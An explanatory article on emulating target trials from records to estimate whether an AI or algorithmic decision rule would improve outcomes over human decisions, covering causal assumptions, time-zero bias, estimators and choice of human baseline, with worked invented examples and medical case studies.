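# Estimating from past records whether an AI decision rule would beat human decisions: emulated trials and their assumptions

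## What does it mean to say that an AI rule beats human decisions?

Doctors, judges and welfare caseworkers repeatedly make the same kind of choice, and their institutions record what they chose and what happened afterwards. From these records, researchers can build software that makes the choice itself, such as whether to start dialysis or wait, or whether to release a defendant or detain him. The software would choose better than the people who choose now if its choices led to better results. The obvious way to find out is an experiment that randomly assigns cases to the software or to people, but for most such systems nobody has run one.

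Statisticians use emulated trials as a substitute for randomized ones. They write down the protocol of the randomized trial they would run if they could (the target trial) and analyse existing records, following that protocol as closely as the records allow. The result is an estimate of how many more or fewer deaths, operations or new arrests there would have been if the software had decided every case.

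### Rules, records and outcomes that nobody saw

A decision rule, or policy, is a function that takes the recorded facts of a case and returns an action. It doesn't have to involve machine learning. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues, 2025) gives the World Health Organization's rabies guidelines as an example: no treatment for someone who has only touched or fed an animal, vaccination after a minor scratch, and vaccination plus immunoglobulin after a bite. A neural network that takes two hundred laboratory values and returns "treat" or "wait" is also a decision rule.

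The log of past decisions has one row per case, with the recorded facts X, the action A that a human chose, and the outcome Y. The humans may have relied on any information, including information that was not recorded. Their decisions are called the standard of care in medicine, and can be called current human decisions in other fields.

Each case also has a potential outcome for every available action, which is the outcome it would have had under that action. With two actions, these are Y(1) if treated and Y(0) if not. The log contains only the outcome under the action taken. This is also the outcome under the rule if the rule agrees with the human; otherwise, the outcome under the rule was not observed.

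The quantity of interest is the average rule effect:

E[Y(rule)] − E[Y]

Here E means the average over all cases, Y(rule) is the potential outcome under the action the rule returns for that case, and Y is the outcome that followed the human's decision. If Y counts deaths, a negative difference means fewer deaths under the rule. The name comes from *A comprehensive framework for the evaluation of individual treatment rules* (Grolleau, Petit and Porcher, 2022). Hruza and colleagues call the same difference clinical utility.

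An invented log of 1,000 patients shows the arithmetic. The only recorded fact is whether a patient is at low or high risk.

| Recorded risk | Doctors' choice | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Treated | 200 | 20 |
| Low | Not treated | 400 | 40 |
| High | Treated | 100 | 20 |
| High | Not treated | 300 | 90 |

Under the doctors, 170 of 1,000 patients died, or 17%. Suppose the rule is to treat high-risk patients and nobody else. Untreated low-risk patients died at a rate of 10%, and treated high-risk patients at a rate of 20%. If those rates would hold for everyone in each risk group, the rule's average is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, and the average rule effect is −3 percentage points. (That "if" is carrying a lot of weight.)

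Grolleau and colleagues show that, under the assumptions set out below, the same effect can take another form:

E[(r(X) − π(X)) × τ(X)]

Here r(X) is 1 where the rule recommends treatment and 0 where it does not. The propensity score π(X) is the probability that the human treated a patient with those recorded facts, and τ(X) is the average effect of treatment on such patients. The rule can therefore change average outcomes only among patients it treats at a different rate than people do, and the size of the change depends on the effect of treatment on those patients. In the invented log, the whole difference between the rule and the doctors comes from the high-risk group, which makes up 40% of patients. The rule treats all of them and the doctors treated a quarter, a gap of 0.75. Treatment lowers mortality in this group by 10 points, so the rule changes overall mortality by 0.4 × 0.75 × (−10)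 = −3 points.

Whether a rule beats human decisions therefore depends on both the rule and the particular human practice it is compared with. Grolleau and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary disease for which treatment helps patients aged 40 to 60 and harms those aged 60 to 80. They apply the same optimal rule to two populations. The rule lowers ten-year mortality by 16 percentage points where doctors already tended to treat younger patients, and by 24 points where they tended to treat older ones.

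### Why an accurate prediction does not settle it

Many medical AI systems make predictions, such as a patient's risk of death or relapse, and their developers usually report how accurate these are. Accuracy measures how well a model predicts what happens to patients under the care they have been getting. Choosing between actions requires knowing how the outcome would differ under each, and a very accurate model can still be useless or even harmful for making that choice.

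van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, construct a case. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to end-stage patients, because of the side effects, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the model predicts well. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner still, and the model now separates short survivors from long ones even better than before. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would record a success. The example is hypothetical, but van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a general result for a simple setting, in which doctors had previously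 treated everyone or no one and the new model splits patients by a single yes-or-no feature. A sizeable class of models there does harm and still discriminates well after deployment.

Outside medicine, the gap between prediction and outcome is at least as large. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that risk models seldom affect final outcomes directly, since they often only inform someone's decision.

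Randomized trials of the treatment can fail to close the gap, as Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019) show in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, using the history of Oncotype DX. Oncotype DX is a score computed from the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumour, and it predicts whether the cancer will come back elsewhere in the body. Doctors use it to decide whether a patient needs chemotherapy on top of hormonal therapy. The initial support for that use came from a trial that had randomized patients to hormonal therapy with or without chemotherapy. Researchers reanalysed the trial's data and found that the benefit of chemotherapy varied with the score.

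That finding is about the treatment and does not show that a rule based on the score does better than usual practice, which at the time was chemotherapy for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chemotherapy prevents 15 recurrences per hundred patients with high scores and 2 per hundred with low scores. The benefit varies a great deal with the score, but if only recurrence counts, treating everyone still beats the rule because low-score patients also benefit.

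A later trial, TAILORx, came closer to comparing the rule with usual practice. Its investigators gave hormonal therapy alone to patients with low scores and added chemotherapy for those with high scores. They randomly assigned only patients with scores from 11 to 25, the range reported in *Prognostic Cancer Gene Expression Signatures*, to one treatment or the other. In that middle group, hormonal therapy alone was not inferior. But no low-scoring patients were assigned chemotherapy, which they would have received in usual practice, so the trial could not compare the whole rule with that practice. Sachs and colleagues concluded that several randomized trials had still not directly compared one of the best-known prediction-based rules in medicine with the standard of care.

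In May 2026 a trial of the missing kind reported results, though for a different gene test, Prosigna. The OPTIMA investigators randomized 4,429 patients to chemotherapy plus hormonal therapy or to a rule that gave chemotherapy only to those with Prosigna scores above 60. After five years, 91.8% of the patients on standard treatment were alive and free of invasive breast cancer, compared with 90.3% of those treated by the rule, according to The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial*. The researchers had agreed in advance, in consultation with patients and clinicians, to accept a difference of up to 3 percentage points, according to University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026).

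So the rule's estimated average effect on this outcome was −1.5 points, slightly worse than usual care but within the margin. The argument for using the rule is that 68% of patients had low scores and could skip chemotherapy. Whether the rule "beat" usual care depends on whether Y includes chemotherapy's side effects. Sachs and colleagues recommend that Y combine benefits, side effects and costs where the data permit, and that researchers fix the weights beforehand.

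### Why the direct experiment is rare

A randomized comparison of the rule and usual care is the best evidence because randomization makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including unrecorded ones. The difference between the groups' average outcomes then estimates the average rule effect, and we don't need to know why particular patients got particular treatments.

Grolleau and colleagues give several reasons why such trials are uncommon. Rules often recommend what doctors would have done anyway, so the expected effect across a whole population is small, and detecting it requires a very large sample. Health agencies also supervise decision rules less strictly than drugs, so developers have little incentive to run trials and little funding for them.

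A trial comparing a rule with human decisions can need a very large sample, because the rule may change the decision for only a small share of patients. Suppose a treatment lowers mortality from 20% to 10% in the patients who need it. A trial in those patients would need about 200 people per arm for the usual 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If a rule changes the decision for one patient in ten, with the same 10-point benefit each time, it lowers overall mortality by only one point, and detecting a fall from 20% to 19% takes roughly 25,000 people per arm. OPTIMA enrolled more than 4,400 patients to show only that its rule was not much worse, even though the rule changed the treatment of about two-thirds of the patients it covered.

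Incentives help explain why so few AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes. Most devices reach the American market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier product, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whatever the evidence on outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and 3 to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. These counts are probably somewhat low, since Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trial registrations through links in the agency's summaries and could have missed trials begun later. Nearly four-fifths of the devices are radiology tools, many of which do not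 choose a treatment. Even allowing for both limitations, very few devices have been tested against usual care on patient outcomes.

### What the records must satisfy

Without randomization, we have to estimate the rule's average outcome from cases in which a human took the action the rule would have taken. Three assumptions justify this estimate.

Consistency links the recorded outcomes to the potential outcomes: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). The outcome recorded after an action is the outcome the case would have had if the rule had ordered that action. This can fail if "treated" in the records means treated promptly by a specialist, while the rule would order the treatment on any ward at any hour. The notation Y(a) also requires that one patient's outcome does not depend on what other patients receive, which is doubtful for a rule that would triple the demand for intensive-care beds.

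No unmeasured confounding means that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the human's choice gives no further information about how the case would have fared under either action. In symbols, Y(a) is independent of A given X, for each action a. A confounder is anything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The analysis can adjust for recorded confounders by comparing cases that have the same values for them. The assumption fails when, for example, a doctor withholds treatment from patients who look frail and the records don't include frailty.

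Positivity requires that, in every kind of case, people sometimes did what the rule recommends for that case. Formally, P(A = r(x) | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs. Sachs and colleagues mention new cancer drugs as a clear violation. If no doctor has prescribed a drug, no one can estimate from the records how a rule that prescribes it would perform.

With these in hand the derivation is short. Take all cases with recorded facts x. Their average outcome under the rule is the average of Y(r(x)). By no unmeasured confounding, this equals the average of Y(r(x)) among just those cases where the human chose r(x). By consistency, that is their average recorded outcome. Positivity guarantees that there are such cases to average. Doing the same for every x, and weighting each x by how common it is among all cases, gives

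E[Y(rule)] = E{ E[Y | X, A = r(X)] }

The right-hand side contains only quantities in the log. Analysts can estimate it in several ways, by modelling outcomes or by reweighting cases. The argument also applies outside medicine. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the same three kinds of assumptions to compare judges deciding alone, judges who see an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm deciding alone.

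### Only one side of the comparison needs them

E[Y], the average outcome under human decisions, can be estimated directly from the records because every eligible person in them received the standard of care. Sachs and colleagues remark that estimating it "requires no additional assumptions". The analyst does not need to know why doctors made the decisions they did, but must still allow for sampling error and decide which period and which patients make a fair baseline. The three causal assumptions apply only to the estimate for the rule. If any of them fails, the resulting error carries over fully into the estimated difference, because the human estimate has no matching error to cancel it.

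In the invented log, the doctors did not treat 300 high-risk patients, 90 of whom died. The 14% estimate for the rule assumes that only 60 would have died with treatment, because treated high-risk patients died at a rate of 20%. But the doctors may not have treated these patients because they could see that treatment would not help. In that case, 90 would have died anyway, and the rule's true average is 17%, the same as the doctors'. If treatment would have harmed them, so that 105 died, the rule's average is 18.5% and the doctors did better. The table and the human average of 17% are the same in all three cases.

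Unrecorded information therefore matters in two separate ways. First, it can make the humans better than any rule restricted to the records, and E[Y] fully reflects that advantage. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) stresses that even the best rule, correctly learned from a large and perfectly run randomized experiment, is not guaranteed to outperform people who know relevant things that the experiment did not record. A doctor, for example, sees how a patient walks in and hears how she breathes. Such an experiment has no confounding, so the humans' advantage there reflects better decisions.

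In ordinary records, the same information can also bias the estimate of the rule's own average upward or downward. An analyst can check for failures of positivity by counting how often people took the recommended action in each kind of case, but no such count can detect confounding, because the log would look the same with or without it.

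## How is a trial of a decision rule emulated from records?

Many studies of records go wrong because the researchers set up the comparison badly, which is a simpler problem than hidden information. For instance, they follow one group from an earlier point than the other, or sort patients into groups by what happened to them later. Randomized trials mostly avoid such errors because, before the first patient enrols, the protocol fixes who may enter, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. Researchers using records can avoid them too by writing the target trial's protocol first.

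### Writing the protocol first

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, describe the method for comparing drugs. Their protocol has seven parts: the eligibility criteria, the treatment strategies, how participants are assigned to the strategies, the follow-up period, the outcome, the causal contrast (the effect of being assigned to a strategy, or of actually following it) and the analysis plan. Researchers check whether the records can support each part of the ideal trial. For example, they cannot use billing records to emulate a trial that excludes women whose mammograms show calcifications, because those records show that a mammogram took place but not what it found. They then have to decide whether a trial that also admits these women would answer a question worth asking. Hernán and Robins expect researchers to repeat this process several times before the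 protocol and the records match.

Records can only be used to emulate a pragmatic trial, which compares strategies under ordinary conditions, with doctors and patients who know which treatment the patient is getting. This is a minor limitation for a decision rule, which would be used under those conditions anyway.

In 2025 two leading medical journals published the TARGET statement, a reporting standard for such studies. *Transparent reporting of observational studies emulating a target trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 items that authors should report. The central items come in pairs. Authors describe each part of the target trial and how they carried out that part with the data they had, so readers can see where the two differ. If one of the strategies is "usual care", such as the human decisions that a decision rule is compared with, authors should also describe what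 it consisted of.

Cashin and colleagues advise against using the phrase "emulated trial" in abstracts, because readers may mistake the study for a randomized one. Papers on decision rules use the phrase anyway. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" itself, because no analysis of records can reproduce random assignment or blinding.

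Until recently, most emulation studies did not use a reporting standard. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 49 emulation studies had used any reporting guidance, and that only 35% of such studies were registered. Registration seems especially useful for decision rules, because an analyst can try hundreds of cutoffs and treatment combinations in an afternoon, and without a registered protocol nobody else can tell how many were tried.

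### The Crohn's disease protocol

Sachs and colleagues adapted the method from drugs to decision rules, using Crohn's disease as their example. Crohn's is a chronic inflammation of the gut that sometimes leads to major abdominal surgery. Doctors can start a newly diagnosed patient on thiopurines, which suppress the immune system, or on thiopurines plus a biologic drug. The proposed rule gives the combination to patients whom a model predicts to be at high risk of surgery within five years, and thiopurines alone to those at low risk.

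| Part of the protocol | In the target trial | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with Crohn's disease and no previous major abdominal surgery | The same criteria, applied with facts known by that date |
| Time zero | Randomization, shortly after diagnosis | The date on which the patient meets the criteria |
| Possible actions | Thiopurines alone, or the combination | The treatment that the patient started within two weeks |
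| Rule arm | The rule chooses the treatment | No patients of its own; the analyst estimates its average |
| Standard-of-care arm | Doctors choose as usual | Every eligible patient |
| Outcome | Major abdominal surgery within five years | The same |
| Comparison | Difference in the proportion having surgery | The same, after adjustment for recorded confounders |

The target trial randomizes patients between the rule and their doctors rather than between the two treatments, which changes how the emulation assigns patients to arms. When Hernán and Robins compare two drugs, they put each patient in the arm that matches the drug she took and leave out patients who took neither. In the Crohn's protocol, every patient received the standard of care, so every patient belongs in that arm, including those whose doctors chose what the rule would have chosen.

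The two-week allowance is a grace period. Few patients start a drug on the day of diagnosis, so no hospital could run a trial that required it. Some patients may have surgery within the two weeks, before their treatment has started. Sachs and colleagues count them in both arms, whatever treatment they received.

The outcome, surgery, is partly a doctor's decision. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the stronger treatment may wait longer before operating, so a real drop in the rate of surgery would not necessarily mean less disease.

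Sachs and colleagues also divide the patients at random into three groups before any analysis. The analyst builds the prediction model in the first group. In the second, the analyst chooses the cutoff between low and high risk and estimates how patients on each side of it would do under each treatment, which determines what the rule recommends. (In this example, expert opinion had already excluded biologics for low-risk patients.) The analyst uses the third group only to compare the finished rule with the standard of care, and Sachs and colleagues suggest keeping its data out of the working environment until then. They split the patients because a rule picked for doing best in one set of patients did best there partly by luck, so testing it on the same patients would overstate its benefit. If the rule comes from elsewhere, such as a published guideline, the analyst can use all the patients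 for the comparison.

Sachs and colleagues ran only the last stage, the comparison itself, on simulated patients. The data already marked each patient as high or low risk, and the code applied a fixed rule. The estimated effect was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.05), or about 11 fewer patients per hundred having surgery under the rule. The simulation code gave the combination a benefit in patients above a certain risk, so a rule that targets high-risk patients was bound to do well, and the estimate is not evidence about Crohn's disease. The exercise shows how to get from a finished rule and a set of records to an estimate with an interval.

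Sachs and colleagues call the quantity an intention-to-treat effect. In a real trial, that effect would include patients whose doctors overrode the rule. But their calculation assumes that every patient gets the treatment the rule recommends, so it estimates the average rule effect under perfect compliance.

### Why the starting date matters

Time zero is the date follow-up starts. In a randomized trial, the patient also qualifies and joins an arm on that date. In records, these three dates can differ. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) show in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* that separating them biases the result even when the records contain every confounder.

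One example concerns aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. Follow-up starts a month after the operation, and the researcher puts patients in the aspirin group if they later fill at least three prescriptions. If filling three prescriptions takes a year, nobody in the aspirin group can have died during the first year, which epidemiologists call immortal time. The aspirin group will therefore have lower mortality even if aspirin does nothing.

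The same error can make a useless rule appear to beat doctors. Suppose a rule gives the combination to all of 1,000 high-risk Crohn's patients, and the combination works no better than thiopurines alone. Doctors intend to give it to half of them. A hundred patients, 50 from each half, need surgery before any treatment has started. Of the other 900, 180 (20%) have surgery later. In total, 280 patients (28%) have surgery, whether the rule or the doctors decide.

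Now suppose an analyst estimates the rule's average from the patients who actually started the combination. Of these 450 patients, 90 (20%) had surgery. The standard-of-care arm includes everyone and has a surgery rate of 28%. The rule seems to prevent 8 operations per hundred patients, but this difference comes entirely from leaving the early operations out of the rule's arm. If the analyst instead counts the 100 early operations in both arms and applies the 20% only to the remaining 900 patients, the rule's average is also 28% and the effect is zero.

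This repair assumes that the rule could not have prevented the early operations, which is plausible for two weeks but much less so for six months. For longer grace periods, Hernán and Robins describe cloning. The analyst assigns a copy of each patient to every strategy that the patient's data fit at time zero, and stops following a copy on the day the patient departs from its strategy. The analyst then gives extra weight to the remaining copies of similar patients, to make up for the copies no longer followed. If a patient dies while the data still fit two strategies, the death is counted under both, so it favors neither.

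Errors of this kind are common and can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. It also describes a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time in the design, the hazard ratio was 0.56, which would mean that at any given moment treated patients were dying at roughly half the rate of the others. When the researchers emulated an existing trial, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with that trial's result and with no benefit.

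In another of their cases, about how long to give chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, the flawed design gave a hazard ratio of 3.33 against the shorter course. Hansford and colleagues report that the emulation and the randomized trial both gave 0.96. The case is much clearer evidence that the flawed design failed than that the emulation succeeded, because the emulation's interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14 and would have been compatible with very different trial results.

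Including people who were already on a treatment at time zero can also bias the comparison. An early study compared women who were using hormone therapy with women who were not, and suggested that the therapy protected against coronary heart disease. A later randomized trial found that it raised the risk. Women harmed soon after starting the therapy were less likely to be among the current users in the early study. When other researchers reanalyzed that study's data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, they also found a raised risk.

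Some patients qualify for a trial many times. For example, a woman may be eligible to start hormone therapy in every month from age 51 to 65. Hernán and Robins recommend either using one eligible date, such as the earliest or a random one, or using all of them and starting a new, overlapping trial at each. Using all of them includes more data, but the same woman appears repeatedly, and the analyst has to account for that when calculating the confidence interval.

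Hruza and colleagues point out that emulating a trial of a decision rule, unlike a trial of a drug, requires the rule's inputs to be available at time zero. In their arthritis study, they looked back up to six months for a blood measurement needed to apply the guideline. A rule that needs thirty recent laboratory values may leave few eligible patients, and those patients may be unusual, since doctors tend to order more tests for patients who worry them.

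### Estimating the rule's average

After settling the protocol, the analyst has to estimate what would have happened if the rule had decided every case. Grolleau and colleagues give the formulas for a choice between two actions. We can compare the formulas on the invented log of 1,000 patients, changing the number of deaths among treated low-risk patients from 20 to 24 so that treatment does slight harm in that group.

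| Recorded risk | Doctors' choice | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Treated | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Low | Not treated | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| High | Treated | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| High | Not treated | 300 | 90 | 30% |

Under the doctors 174 patients died, or 17.4%. The rule again treats high-risk patients and nobody else.

**G-computation** predicts each patient's outcome under the rule from a model of outcomes. Let μ₁(X) be the average outcome among treated patients with recorded facts X, and μ₀(X) the average among untreated ones. The estimated effect is

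(1/n) Σ [ r(Xᵢ) μ₁(Xᵢ) + (1 − r(Xᵢ)) μ₀(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ ]

The sum runs over all n patients. The first two terms select the prediction for the action that the rule recommends, and the last subtracts the patient's observed outcome. In the log, each of the 600 low-risk patients gets a prediction of 10% and each of the 400 high-risk patients gets 20%. The predicted deaths are 60 + 80 = 140, so the average predicted mortality under the rule is 14.0% and the effect is −3.4 percentage points.

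The model is a table of death rates when there is only one recorded fact, but with dozens of facts the analyst needs a regression or a machine-learning model. That model has to include every recorded confounder, even those the rule ignores. Sachs and colleagues fit separate regressions for low-risk and high-risk patients. They warn that developers seldom choose a risk model's inputs with causes in mind. Some inputs may be colliders, variables that two other factors both influence. Grouping patients by a score that contains a collider can create a link between treatment and outcome that the treatment did not cause.

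**Inverse probability weighting** needs no model of outcomes. It uses only the patients for whom the doctor did what the rule recommends. In the log these are the 400 untreated low-risk patients and the 100 treated high-risk patients, and 60 of the 500 died, which is 12%. That figure is too low, because 80% of these patients are at low risk, compared with 60% of all patients. The remedy is to weight each patient by one over the probability of agreement:

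(1/n) Σ [ Cᵢ/eᵢ − 1 ] Yᵢ

Here Cᵢ is 1 if doctor and rule agreed on patient i and 0 if not. The probability of agreement, eᵢ, is π(Xᵢ) where the rule recommends treatment and 1 − π(Xᵢ) where it does not. Doctors left two-thirds of low-risk patients untreated, so each of those patients counts 1.5 times and their 40 deaths become 60. They treated a quarter of high-risk patients, so each of those counts four times and their 20 deaths become 80. The total is 140 again. (Importance sampling, which machine-learning researchers use for sequences of decisions, multiplies such weights together.)

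**The doubly robust estimator** combines the two. It starts with the outcome model's prediction under the rule, written qᵢ, and corrects it by the weighted errors that the model makes among patients for whom doctor and rule agreed:

(1/n) Σ [ qᵢ + (Cᵢ/eᵢ)(Yᵢ − qᵢ) − Yᵢ ]

If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero and so does the correction, as in the log. The correction matters when the model is wrong, for example because an analyst left out risk. The model then predicts a death rate of 14.7% for every treated patient and 18.6% for every untreated one, so g-computation estimates the rule's average death rate at 17.0% and almost all of the rule's estimated advantage disappears.

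The doubly robust formula corrects those predictions using the patients for whom doctor and rule agreed. The model predicts 74.3 deaths among the untreated low-risk patients, where 40 occurred, and 14.7 among the treated high-risk patients, where 20 occurred. Multiplying the errors by the weights and adding the results gives −34.3 × 1.5 + 5.3 × 4, or about −30 deaths per thousand patients, which brings the estimate back to 14.0%.

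The next table is the equivalent for a propensity model that omits risk and gives every patient a 0.3 probability of treatment. The entries are estimates of the rule's average death rate.

| | G-computation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models include risk | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Outcome model omits risk | 17.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Propensity model omits risk | 14.0% | 12.4% | 14.0% |
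| Both omit risk | 17.0% | 12.4% | 13.9% |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either model is correct. When both are wrong, the error within each risk group is the product of the two models' errors, which tends to be small if those errors are small. Here the errors in the two groups also have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the 13.9% in the bottom row is partly luck. Unmeasured confounding can still bias the estimate, because both models can use only what is in the records.

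### Where the difference comes from

The effect also equals E[(r(X) − π(X)) × τ(X)]. Among patients with recorded facts X, doctors treat a share π(X), so the average outcome under the doctors is μ₀(X) + π(X)τ(X). The rule treats all of these patients or none, so the average under the rule is μ₀(X) + r(X)τ(X). Subtracting the doctors' average from the rule's leaves (r(X) − π(X))τ(X), and averaging this over all patients gives the effect.

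The high-risk group is the same as in the original log and again contributes −3.0 points. In the low-risk group, the rule treats nobody and the doctors treated a third. Treatment raises mortality by 2 points, so this group contributes 0.6 × (−1/3) × 2 = −0.4 points. The sum is −3.4 points, as before.

Grolleau and colleagues find this version less practical for estimation because it requires an estimate of the treatment effect for each kind of patient. It is still worth computing because it shows how much of a rule's advantage comes from treating more people and how much from sparing people a treatment that harms them, and a hospital might trust one of those findings but doubt the other.

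### How far to trust the interval

The emulation calculates both averages from the same patients, whereas the two arms of a real trial contain different people, and the confidence interval has to account for this overlap. Sachs and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the evaluation patients, with replacement, and recompute the difference between the averages. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

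The overlap between the arms can change the conclusion. For the invented log, the standard large-sample formula for the difference gives an interval from −6.4 to −0.4 points. An analyst who treated the arms as two separate groups of 1,000 people would get −7.7 to +0.9 points and report that the rule might be worse than the doctors. In the correct calculation, about 60% of the variance comes from the 100 treated high-risk patients, each of whom represents four patients.

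The interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were in the evaluation group. Sachs and colleagues keep the rule fixed while resampling, so the interval does not reflect how the rule might have differed if they had built it from other patients. It also doesn't account for confounding or a wrong time zero.

Hruza and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true effect. Each patient had two recorded facts and received one of three treatments, and there was no unmeasured confounding. The team generated 2,000 datasets for each setting and sample size, and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true effect. This share, called the coverage, should be 0.95.

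They tried two versions each of weighting and g-computation. One version models the treatments themselves, while the other considers only whether the patient got what the rule recommends. The second version needs only a yes-or-no variable, but medical knowledge is little help in specifying it, because doctors chose the treatments before the rule existed and so could not have considered whether they agreed with it.

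| Setting and method | 2,000 patients | 500 patients | 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule; weighting | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Rule no better than usual care; weighting | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30–0.32 |
| Rule no better than usual care; g-computation from treatments | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Rule no better than usual care; g-computation from agreement, wrong model | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

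With 2,000 patients and correct models, the intervals from all four methods contained the true value about 95% of the time. With 200 patients, in the setting where the rule was exactly as good as usual care, the weighting estimates were off by 9 percentage points on average, and about seven in ten of their intervals missed the true value of zero.

A likely reason is that small samples contain some kinds of patient for whom no doctor did what the rule recommends. The plain weighting formula gives these patients no weight, as if none of them would have had the outcome. When the outcome is bad, this makes the rule look better than it is.

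G-computation from the treatments performed well at every sample size, but its outcome model had exactly the form that Hruza and colleagues had used to generate the data, an advantage that no real analyst has.

The bottom row of the table shows how a wrong outcome model can bias the estimate. Hruza and colleagues left out a yes-or-no fact that changed a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, and the estimate was off by about 9 points at every sample size. With 200 patients the interval was wide enough to include the true value two times in three, but with 2,000 it was narrow and never included it. A large dataset therefore does not make up for a bad model, and the narrow interval it produces may be more misleading than a wide one. The comparison did not include a doubly robust estimator.

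The sample sizes in the table refer to the patients left for the final comparison. A register of 6,000 patients, divided equally in three as Sachs and colleagues propose, leaves 2,000, and a hospital's own file of 600 leaves 200. Running both g-computation and weighting is worthwhile at either size. If their estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the models is wrong. Both estimates may still be biased by the same unrecorded fact even when they agree.

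## Which human baseline should the rule be compared with?

G-computation and weighting both estimate the average outcome under the rule. So far, the human baseline has been the average outcome in the records. That average is easy to calculate, but it reflects the decisions people made in the years and places the records cover. A hospital deciding whether to use a rule may care more about how it compares with its doctors' current decisions, the official guideline, or a rule simple enough to print on a card.

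| Baseline | Question it answers | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average past practice | Would outcomes in those years have been better if the rule had decided? | The average recorded outcome |
| Current practice, after a change | Would the rule improve on what people do now? | Recent records, or an estimate of how today's decisions would have turned out |
| Guideline enforced to the letter | Should this rule replace the official one? | A version of the guideline that a computer can apply |
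| Simple rule of thumb | Does the complicated model add anything? | A rule that a sensible person would use |
| Best human decision-makers | Could better training achieve as much? | A fair way to identify them |
| People aided by existing tools | Does the rule improve on the tools people already have? | Records from after the tools arrived |

The comparison can give very different results depending on the baseline. In the invented log of 1,000 patients, average mortality is 14.0% under the rule that treats only high-risk patients. The next table compares this rule with five baselines, again assuming that the death rates in the log would hold for everyone in each risk group.

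| Baseline | Mortality | Effect of the rule, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 18.0% | −4.0 |
| The doctors in the log | 17.4% | −3.4 |
| Doctors who now treat three-quarters of high-risk patients, not one-quarter | 15.4% | −1.4 |
| Treat everyone | 15.2% | −1.2 |
| Excellent doctors, who treat 90% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients | 14.5% | −0.5 |

### Past and present practice

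*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) represents current human decisions as a function π₀(X, U), where X is the recorded facts and U is whatever else influenced the humans. The proposed algorithm uses only X. The recorded average already includes any benefit the humans got from using U.

The analyst can calculate that average only if the records contain the outcome of every case. Suppose doctors order a diagnostic test for some patients, and nobody learns whether the others had the disease. If the outcome of interest is a missed diagnosis, the doctors' average is partly unknown, and estimating it also requires assumptions.

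Sachs and colleagues average over every eligible patient. Hruza and colleagues add that all of those patients must have had access, at least in principle, to the treatments the rule can recommend. If a drug reached the market halfway through the period, earlier patients don't belong in the comparison, because including them would credit the rule with the effect of the drug's arrival.

When practice has changed, the simplest remedy is to use only recent years, which leaves a smaller sample. The alternative is to estimate how today's decisions would have turned out for the patients in the older records, as in the third row of the table. The 15.4% in that row was estimated, not observed, by applying the log's death rates to patients who would now get a different treatment. This requires the same causal assumptions as the rule's average. The estimate also leaves out improvements unrelated to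 who gets treated, such as better nursing.

### Guidelines, rules of thumb and better doctors

A guideline written precisely enough is itself a decision rule. Hruza and colleagues therefore propose a second comparison, E[Y(rule)] − E[Y(guideline)], where Y(guideline) is the outcome if every doctor followed the guideline exactly. They reason that a new rule will at best become the next guideline. The usual comparison assumes that doctors always follow the new rule but counts the old guideline only as they actually used it, so some of the apparent gain may come from closer adherence.

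The causal assumptions now apply to estimates for both the rule and the guideline, but only for patients to whom the two would assign different treatments. When both would assign the same treatment, the difference in outcomes is zero.

Another useful comparison is between the enforced guideline and what doctors did while it was in force. If the doctors did better, they may have had good reasons for departing from the guideline, perhaps ones that aren't in the records. Hruza and colleagues say researchers should always consider the gap between the two before replacing a guideline.

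Comparing the AI rule with a rule of thumb shows how much of the gain requires a complicated model. In the invented log, treating everyone achieves 2.2 points of the 3.4-point gain, and using the patient's risk adds the other 1.2. Using risk also reduces the number of treatments from 1,000 to 400, an advantage that doesn't show up if the outcome counts only deaths.

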